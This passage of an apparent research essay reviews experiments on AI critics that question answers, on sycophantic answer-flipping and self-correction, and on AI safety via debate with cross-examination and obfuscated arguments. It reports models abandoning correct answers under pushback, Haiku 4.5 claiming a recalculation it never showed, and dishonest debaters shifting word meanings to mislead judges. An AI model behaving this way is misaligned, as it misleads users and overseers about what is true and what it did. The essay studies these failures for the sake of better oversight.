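The curious agents' instructions also differed in ways that had nothing to do with questions. In the stereotype task, for example, they told the agents to be open to revising their views and to aim for a fair consensus. So Borah and colleagues ran a control in which both groups received this advice. One group then had to ask exactly one question that probed the reasoning so far. The other had to review the reasoning directly, without asking anything. Each group had three agents and two rounds, and the researchers used 60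 examples per task for each of two models:

| Task | Model | With a question | Direct review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding stereotypes | DeepSeek 7B | 60.9% | 59.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | Mistral 7B | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek 7B | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 66.7% | 66.0% (see below) |
| StrategyQA | DeepSeek 7B | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| StrategyQA | Mistral 7B | 80.0% | 70.0% |
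| ETHICS | DeepSeek 7B | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| ETHICS | Mistral 7B | 30.0% | 20.0% |

This study meets more of the standard than either earlier study. The same model asks and reviews, the amount of discussion is similar, and both groups get another attempt. The group that asks does better in six of the eight rows, so the result leans towards questions.

The numbers are too unreliable to support a much stronger conclusion. With 60 examples, a gain of ten points is six more correct answers. The paper lists Mistral's gain on CommonsenseQA as 6.7 points, which doesn't match the two scores it reports. The second score, 66.0%, was probably meant to be 60.0%, because no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 66.0%. On the same test, DeepSeek scored 13.3% with direct review, although guessing among five options would score 20% and the model had scored about 66% in the main experiment. Something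 else must have been lowering its scores, perhaps answers in a format that the scoring program could not read. If so, the apparent 13-point gain from asking questions may only mean that the program could read more of the answers.

Direct review also differs slightly from a stated critique. The reviewing agents had to check for missed facts or assumptions and recommend an answer, but they did not have to tell another agent what was wrong with its reasoning. A stricter experiment would have one group ask about a suspected mistake and the other state it.

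A second control tested whether any kind of question would work as well. Borah and colleagues told the agents to ask one question that checked the group's current reasoning, but not to raise new perspectives, uncertainties or overlooked assumptions. These generic questions did about as well as the curious ones on the reasoning tests and better at finding the concept that links several things. They did much worse on the stereotype task and produced less varied stories. Story novelty (higher is better) was 0.647 with curious questions, 0.579 with generic ones and 0.600 with none.

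The content of a question seems to matter when a task rewards new perspectives. That is encouraging for a critic that looks for unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that only men should do the heavy work. For finding errors in a calculation, this experiment gives little reason to prefer an exploratory question to a simple check. The comparison is also limited because many of the "curious" questions were fairly generic. The researchers classified 72% of those about scientific hypotheses as questions that could have applied to almost any hypothesis.

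### Longer questioning is not always better

Holub and colleagues tested whether more rounds of questioning improve the output of their system for writing classroom discussion questions. They let the critic end some dialogues once it judged the output good enough, and fixed the others at five or ten rounds. A larger model then compared the results in pairs.

Stopping when the critic was satisfied generally gave the best results, and running ten rounds gave the least clear questions. Longer dialogues were sometimes almost as deep, but they tended to become wordy or drift off topic. Stopping early is also more practical because it takes less compute.

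The same study gives weaker evidence that the coaching itself worked. Holub and colleagues compared the coached questions with ones that the same model wrote in a single attempt. They used a preference score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the judge had no consistent favourite. The coached questions scored between 0.60 and 0.92 for relevance, depending on how much background the system received, but close to 0.5 for overall quality in every condition. When the system had no information about the pupils or the teaching materials, the coached questions scored only 0.20 for clarity, which means the judge usually found the single-attempt questions clearer.

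Even the gains in relevance may not come from questioning. The coached version used several model calls, while the baseline used one. The critic was also told to aim for clarity, depth and relevance, among other goals, and the judge scored the results on those same qualities. A single prompt that named the criteria, or a critic that stated which one the draft failed, might have done as well. The test used only five questions per condition, all on one school topic, and no human judges. In one of the paper's examples, dialogues with teaching materials lost almost every comparison to dialogues without them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the materials help.

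The other experiments give some support for keeping the questioning short. Borah and colleagues found that moving from two rounds to three reduced accuracy on the reasoning tests and increased stereotyping. When Asad and colleagues used the small Llama model as questioner, it tended to lose track of the discussion in later rounds and ask generic or irrelevant questions. GPT-4o-mini stayed on the subject more reliably, so a capable critic can probably sustain a longer exchange. The small Llama model's generic questions also suggest stopping the exchange when the critic's next question would apply equally well to any other answer.

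## When questioning makes a correct answer worse

Suppose the generator has correctly answered that the price falls 4%. When the critic asks "Are you sure?", the generator may apologise and say that the price is unchanged. Revisions like this count towards the harm rate, and enough of them can cancel the gains reported for questioning systems.

### How a question becomes a hint

People tend to ask "Are you sure?" more often about wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and its users challenge half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they challenge 10 wrong ones and 8 right ones. A challenged answer then has a 56% chance of being wrong, so a generator with no other evidence should doubt it. But if a critic questions every answer, a challenge gives no information about whether the answer is wrong, and the chance of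 an error stays at 20%. A generator that responds to this critic as it would to those users will abandon correct answers for no reason.

Training may well teach generators to do this. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) suggests that user challenges in the training data usually follow a model's mistake, so the model learns to change its answer whenever someone objects. The people who rate answers during training may also contribute. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which raters sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think at the expense of accuracy, and it breaks Socrates' rule that answerers should say only what they believe.

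Answers can also get worse without sycophancy. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight models the same travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset, both in isolation and within a conversation. The models did substantially worse within the conversation, largely because it had several turns. So a second attempt could be worse than the first even if nobody objected. To separate this effect from sycophancy, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for their answer again with and without a challenge, keeping everything else identical. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without being challenged.

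### What the early experiments found

In Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a classification question and a simulated user then challenged the answer. If the model's reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The researchers ran about 67,600 of these conversations, using ten models available in 2023, seven tasks and five challenges. They left out tasks on which a model barely beat guessing, because its accuracy had little room to fall.

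The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Every model lost accuracy, even though each changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and still lost 6.4 points. Because 88% of its initial answers were right, it changed more right answers than wrong ones in total, and a changed wrong answer can still be wrong.

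Wording made a large difference. Scores dropped 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" But none of the five challenges pointed to any part of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a specific question would have done.

In a second experiment from 2023, nobody expressed any disagreement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had a model answer a question, review its own answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without the key:

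| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key prevents any right answer from changing. On a multiple-choice test like CommonsenseQA, it also lets a model work through the options until it reaches the right one. Without the key, the models had to judge their own answers, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not do this reliably. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, so a request to review the answer could easily push a model towards one of them.

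Some of the earlier gains came from incomplete original instructions. In a writing task with set requirements, one published method described the task more fully in its request for revision than in its original instructions, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original instructions, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

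### Newer models give way to different things

Saadat and Nemzer repeated the challenge with four models from 2025 on 200 hard reasoning and mathematics questions. They tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" separately on the same first answers:

| Model | Challenge | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | +2.5 points |
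| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | +0.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | −41 points |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | −33 points |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | −9.5 points |
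| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | +3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | +2 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed its answers after the question but did change them after the flat contradiction. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, and lost half of its right answers after the question, even though it was the milder challenge. A designer therefore can't assume that a critic is safe because it only asks questions.

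Huang and Zhang found the same independence in eleven newer models, using short moral dilemmas. Some challenges asserted the opposite view and others only expressed doubt, and the models' rankings on the two kinds were almost unrelated (the average correlation was −0.01). GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly doubted it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so these figures measure how easily a model changes its verdict, not how often it goes wrong.

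The researchers also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers, and found that a changed answer did not always come with a new calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh calculations in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control, and those replies nearly always ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one case, it had correctly traced a calculation through 54 rounds. When the user disagreed, it said it had recalculated, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

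### When the gains outweigh the losses

The net effect of questioning depends on three numbers: the generator's initial accuracy *a*, the fix rate *f* and the harm rate *h*. Questioning fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ah.

This is positive only if

f/h > a/(1 − a).

Suppose questioning fixes 40% of wrong answers (*f*) and spoils 5% of right ones (*h*). For every 100 answers from a generator that starts at 60% accuracy, questioning fixes 16 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, for a gain of 13 points. If the generator starts at 90%, questioning fixes 4 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 4.5 of the 90 right ones, for a loss of half a point. The gains and losses balance at a starting accuracy of *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is about 89% here.

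Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, states the same relation and gives a real example. When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers to yes/no reading questions, it fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Because 89% of its answers were right to begin with, it fixed 122 and spoiled 159, so its accuracy fell slightly.

Published rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones give very different break-even points. Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard tests. Chain-of-Verification fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, so it would help when the model's accuracy is below about 84%. RARR, a method that looks up evidence before revising, fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, for a break-even point of 91%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two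 small models gave up 42–43% of their right answers under pushback and fixed only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. Such pushback would help only a generator that was wrong at least about three-quarters of the time.

Across 29 open models, Zhang found that self-review without outside evidence lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some of the gains were large but need careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on school mathematics, but Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 82% on a sample from the same test without any revision. Something in Zhang's setup probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers, and self-review recovered only part of the loss.

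The condition is hard to meet for strong generators. At 99% accuracy, *f*/*h* has to exceed 99, so even a critic that fixes 40% of the errors can spoil no more than about one right answer in 250. The few remaining errors are also likely to be hard ones, which lowers *f*. But strong generators may be less likely to abandon a right answer. Gemini 3 Pro's rates under "Are you sure?" suggest that questioning would help up to about 95% accuracy, although that estimate rests on only two spoiled answers. A designer has to measure both rates on the generator being used and decide how much each kind of change matters. If spoiling a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, *f*/*h* has to be twice as high.

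Questioning only suspicious answers can improve the results. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the generator is 90% accurate, the critic would flag 8 wrong answers and 9 right ones in every 100. Questioning only those, at the same fix and harm rates, fixes 3.2 answers and spoils 0.45, so accuracy rises by nearly 3 points instead of falling by half a point. The drawback is that being questioned is now evidence that the answer may be wrong. A generator that learns how the critic chooses which answers to question has good reason to change its answers more readily, including the 9 that were right.

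Repeating the questions brings a similar problem. If both rates stayed constant, each round would move accuracy closer to the break-even point. In practice, models correct the easy errors first. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) let six models revise their answers for up to five rounds. When the models wrote free-form answers, most of the useful changes came in the first round or two, while harmful changes became more common later. When they chose from a list, they made few changes of either kind.

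### When correct criticism changes nothing

A generator can also fail by keeping a wrong answer after the critic correctly challenges it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured this on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using copies of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, organised as either a pipeline or a group discussion. In the pipeline, a planner breaks down the problem, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with criticism. In the group discussion, three peers work on a shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission. Both designs allow critics to state criticisms rather than only ask questions, so the results apply to questioning critics only by analogy.

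Their measure of uptake takes the cases in which a criticism was correct and counts how often the next answer differed from the last. It doesn't require the new answer to be right, so they measure repair separately:

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Uptake of correct criticism | 34% | 94% |
| Repair after correct criticism | 5% | 29% |
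| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise than the peers in the group discussion, but the pipeline was less accurate. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The group acted on criticism more often partly because of the rules, which let a peer block the shared answer by rejecting it but let the pipeline's executor ignore the reviewer. The group discussion also used about 50% more tokens, so acting on criticism more often may not fully explain its higher accuracy.

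Low uptake does have a benefit, because an executor that rarely acts on good criticism also rarely acts on false alarms. But a rough calculation, assuming that every change to a right answer spoils it, still favors the group. Out of 100 warnings, the pipeline would repair about 4 answers and spoil 1, while the group would repair about 18 and spoil 10. The group's net gain is about 8 answers, compared with 3 for the pipeline, even though its critics were wrong much more often.

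Yang and colleagues then tried to raise uptake within the pipeline. When they required the executor to acknowledge each criticism, uptake fell from 34% to 17.5% and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could meet the requirement by writing an acknowledgement without changing its answer. When they placed the criticism directly in the executor's working text, accuracy rose to 86.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that more direct delivery improves uptake, but uptake in that version was only 23%, below the original pipeline's 34%.

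A question might work better than a required acknowledgement because the generator has to give a specific answer, such as "120, then 96". The generator could still repeat that the price is unchanged, and this experiment did not test whether it would.

### Remedies and their evidence

If the critic questions right and wrong answers alike, a challenge no longer hints that the answer is wrong, but the generator has to learn this. Laban and colleagues tried to teach it to Mistral 7B, a small open model, with 10,000 artificial conversations. The right response to a challenge was to change the answer in half of them and to keep it in the other half. Training on a single task made the model worse. With three tasks, 40 different challenges and some general training data, its average loss of accuracy fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. The improvement only partly carried over to the hardest tasks and challenges,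 none of which appeared in training. On those, the loss fell from 26.5 points to 12.9.

Simply telling the generator that its answer may be right or wrong takes much less work. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, and its accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. Asking it to verify the answer and explain the result lowered accuracy only to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. Zhang compared five instructions on the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Neutral wording seems worth using because it reduces the loss, but it doesn't improve accuracy.

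Requiring the model to give a reason before it changes an answer should help more, judging by the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A program or another model must be able to check the reason, because otherwise Haiku's announcement of a recalculation would be enough. A calculation, a test run or a measurement is safer, and it fits the rule in Oliaro and colleagues' question bank that every question must be answerable by measurement.

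A written derivation can also protect a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang placed derivations in Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, some correct and some with an error introduced at one step. The correct derivations helped the model keep right answers. When challenges expressed only doubt, the model held on to wrong answers more firmly if it had seen a flawed derivation than if it had seen only the wrong value. It still corrected the flawed derivations in 38–57% of its replies and abandoned the correct ones in only 4–6%. The protective effect was unclear on a new set of problems.

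The most cautious policy is to keep the first answer unless a check fails, but this works only as well as the check. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo 3 7B had to decide whether to keep or change each of its answers to 1,319 mathematics problems. It kept them all, so the number of correct answers stayed at 533. This is the stubborn extreme that Laban and colleagues warn about, since a model that never changes its answer has a harm rate of zero but also a fix rate of zero. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the related point that a model that learns not to yield to empty pushback can also become worse at revising its answers when given real evidence.

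Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, offers a way to keep the first answer without becoming stubborn. Before reading any feedback, the generator privately records its main claims, what it has done to check each one, and how confident it is. In the price example, it might record that the price ends at 96, that it multiplied 100 by 1.2 and then by 0.8, and that it is 95% confident. When a challenge arrives, the generator follows these rules:

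- If it was confident and the challenge is vague, it keeps the claim and asks what exactly is wrong.
- If it was confident and the challenge is specific, it checks the point and revises only if the check finds an error.
- If it was unsure and the challenge is vague, it asks for clarification before changing anything.
- If it was unsure and the challenge is specific, it fixes that claim and leaves the rest alone.

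Bui tested this with five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations. Fifteen were sound and received a mistaken complaint, and five were flawed and received a valid correction. Across the five models:

| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

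The timing accounts for most of the benefit. According to Bui, this is because a model that has already read the complaint writes a record that agrees with it. That fits another result, from code reviews, where a bare complaint lowered the models' confidence about equally in correct and incorrect work.

In those code reviews, the record cut the share of correct judgements that the models reversed from 12.2% to 0.02%. This was an easy test, because the complaints were vague and the rules instruct a confident model to ignore vague complaints. A better test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with mistaken hints on half and valid hints on the other half. Bui averaged the share of mistaken hints that a model resisted and the share of valid hints that it accepted. The record raised this average by about 6 to 7 points for each of the four models tested. Instructions to stand firm also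 made the models resist more mistaken hints, but made them reject more valid ones too.

All the users in these tests were simulated, and the 75 sound drafts were 15 drafts, each given to five models. The record can also make an early mistake harder to correct. In a test of financial analysis, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, recorded it with confidence, and then held to it despite a helpful hint. Results were mixed for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five. In the code reviews, Argon reversed about a tenth of its correct judgements without the record and none with it. But it spoiled one of the 15 sound drafts when it used the record, having spoiled none without it. When Bui challenged its answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its final accuracy was 68.1% without the record and 63.8% with it.

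## Cross-examination in AI debate

Better instructions can help a generator that abandons right answers too easily, but they help less when a generator has more knowledge than its judge and argues well for a wrong answer. Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of that second problem since the 1980s, in which a weak questioner tests a powerful answerer that may be lying.

### A question the answerer cannot predict

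A graph, in this sense, is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. That is hard to rule out by brute force, since even 30 points can be renamed in more than 10³² ways. Suppose a powerful "prover" tells a much weaker "verifier" that two graphs are different. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe how the verifier can test the claim:

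1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. She asks which graph she started with.
4. She rejects the claim if the prover answers wrongly, and otherwise repeats the test.

If the graphs differ, the renamed copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, the copy could equally have come from either, so the prover has to guess. Each round halves the chance that a cheating prover goes undetected, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million.

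The verifier can check the prover's claim without learning how to compare graphs, because she asks a question that the prover cannot predict and whose answer she knows from her own coin toss. A prover that could see the coin would pass every round whether or not its claim was true. Zhang and colleagues' conference organiser, who spot-checks a schedule at random, uses a weaker form of the same idea.

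Exchanges like this are called interactive proofs. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There may be far too many lines of play to list, but a computer can explore them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

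Shamir's result doesn't help much with arguments in ordinary language. The protocol turns a problem into equations, and the questioner asks about their values at random numbers. Nobody knows how to do that with a claim such as "this drug is safe for children".

### Debate and the halving argument

Debate replaces the random questions with an opposing model that can target the flaws in an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, taking turns making short statements. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one.

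A long calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the debaters disagree about the final state of a computation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, and the judge can check only one step. The liar claims a false final state, and the honest debater asks for the state at the halfway point. Whatever the liar answers, at least one half must contain an error. The honest debater, who knows the true states, picks a half that does and asks about its midpoint. After 20 rounds of halving, only one step is left, and the judge can check it and see that it is wrong.

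In the idealised version, both debaters play as well as possible and the judge can make only a quick check at the end. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that such a judge reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, whereas on her own she could decide only problems that have a quick solution. Debate of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the best play by exploring every possible transcript in turn, using only enough memory to hold one.

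This matches what a single questioned prover achieves in Shamir's theorem, but the judge in a debate only has to check one ordinary step. The result relies on the strong assumptions that the honest debater always knows which half contains the error, and that both debaters can describe each intermediate state in a few words that mean the same thing to everyone.

### What human debaters did in 2019

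*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. Two debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, in front of a judge who didn't understand it. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

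Their early debates did not work well, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question or claim it was too vague to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent understood the question but asked what "density varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

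The team responded with a stricter format in which the debaters broke each argument into a few claims, and one claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim. This format applies the halving argument to debates in ordinary English. It made evasion harder, but it exposed a problem with the words used in the debates.

One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement increases without making the water spill. Each step of the argument is true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning makes both steps true. The debater could therefore switch meanings depending on which step the opponent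 attacked.

A dishonest debater can exploit ambiguous words, as the two brothers in Plato's *Euthydemus* did to refute Cleinias. Penalising whoever speaks ambiguously fails because the honest debater will be ambiguous too. In the debates Barnes and colleagues studied, each argument could have at most 250 characters, and they found that even a plain phrase about displacement had several reasonable meanings.

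### Questioning a frozen copy

Cross-examination was the team's answer to shifting meanings. Under their rules it works as follows:

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters, without knowing anything that happened later.
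4. The debater may put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, and choose one answer to show.
5. The question and answer can then appear in the transcript in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater shows her the result. A language-model debater is easy to copy because the system can rerun the model on the conversation up to that point.

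This differs from the isolated answering used in fact-checking, where the copy usually doesn't see the original claim. Here the copy sees its claim but not which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it lacks the information a debater would need to shift a word's meaning to its advantage.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simple debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the argument narrows to how many there are up to 10. The right answer is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

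Both parts sound right because there are three primes up to 5, and two "between 5 and 10" if that range includes 5. But including it counts 5 twice. The honest debater therefore asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater challenges the false claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count of two and objected that the two parts no longer add up to the total.

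The dishonest debater loses with either definition if it has to stick to one. If different copies give different definitions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The iceberg argument fails in the same way once a copy has said whether "displacement" includes the air.

A debater could still refuse to give a definite answer, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can hardly rely on it later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. They accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

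This also changes what a judge can conclude from a contradiction. Unlike Socrates with Laches, a judge in a debate doesn't need to know which of the conflicting statements is false. She only has to choose between two debaters, and under the rules she must assume that at least one of them is perfectly honest. If one has contradicted himself, she can rule for the other. Her ruling depends heavily on that assumption, since two dishonest debaters could both contradict themselves and leave her no wiser about the answer. Barnes and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't affect the best strategy, which is honesty if it beats every form of lying, but they had not worked out how it would affect models in training.

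Allowing a choice among ten answers could also hurt an honest debater who is slightly unreliable. If each copy has a 5% chance of misreading a question, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will give an odd answer. A judge would need to know how many copies were asked before treating one strange reply as a lie. A reader commenting on the writeup raised a related worry, that a debater might ask a question so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently.

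People cannot be copied, so the team had to approximate the rule. In one version, a debater who heard an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round, have the opponent commit to the answer, and replay the debate from there. In another, which they had not tested, each debater would have a partner outside the room who could be brought in to answer the same question with less context. Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they supported this with a few worked examples rather than a measured rate of correct verdicts.

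### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check. The proof's length and the time needed to check it may both grow exponentially with the length of the problem. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger, though nobody has proved this.

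In one map-colouring problem, a short rule defines which points in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points are neighbours. One debater claims that the network can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. The claim is false in this example, but a full colouring would be too long for the debater to write down or the judge to read.

In an ordinary debate, the liar can invent a colour for each point to suit the colours already mentioned. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask one copy of the liar for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of its neighbour, and neither copy knows what the other has been asked. If the copies all answer from one fixed colouring, some pair of neighbours must share a colour, because no valid colouring exists. The honest debater asks about that pair. If the copies don't answer from a fixed colouring, asking several of them about a single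 point will eventually produce two different colours. In both cases the judge can see the contradiction by reading two short answers.

The halving argument benefits in the same way. It fails in an ordinary debate when the intermediate states are too big for the transcript, because the liar's short description of the halfway point may fit one set of states when the honest debater attacks the first half and a different set when the honest debater attacks the second. With frozen copies, the honest debater can ask for a single digit of a state without anyone writing out the whole state. Detectives get a similar advantage from questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) had already proved a matching theorem about interactive proofs: a verifier can check any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers that cannot communicate.

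The proof relies on the honest debater being able to predict how copies of the opponent will answer, so that it can find the pair of neighbours to ask about. This is plausible when both debaters are the same model, but using the same model may also make training unstable. Each debater has to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where a team loses if its members choose differently. They suspect that such a game has no stable solution.

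### When nobody knows what to ask about

A year later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can build an argument that contains a fatal error without either debater knowing where the error is. Questioning copies of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they answer every question consistently and, in a sense, sincerely.

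The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself and cites a standard test that detects this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above X, so there is none at all. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to start factoring the number to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the standard test's proof.

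Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics debates worried them more. They found they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, using a simple method. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After enough repetitions, either the claim under discussion is true, or the debater has slipped in so many false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

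Barnes had run into this difficulty earlier while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the distances were equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake in it.

The halving argument fails badly when the honest debater doesn't know which step is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. An honest debater who knows which one can reach it in ten halvings. One who has to choose halves at random reaches it in an average of one debate out of 1,024, and the rest end on a correct step.

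Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for the same problems were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is sound and another who says it must be wrong somewhere.

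The results about PSPACE and NEXP avoid this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters are limited to computations of reasonable length, a judge can trust only conclusions about problems in a much smaller class called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a whole proof of manageable length, and a checker can verify it quickly with the help of some random choices. Debate then adds little, since the model could write the proof and the checker could verify all of it.

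### Asking the doubter for numbers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The debaters no longer have the same job. One, the prover, argues for a claim, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

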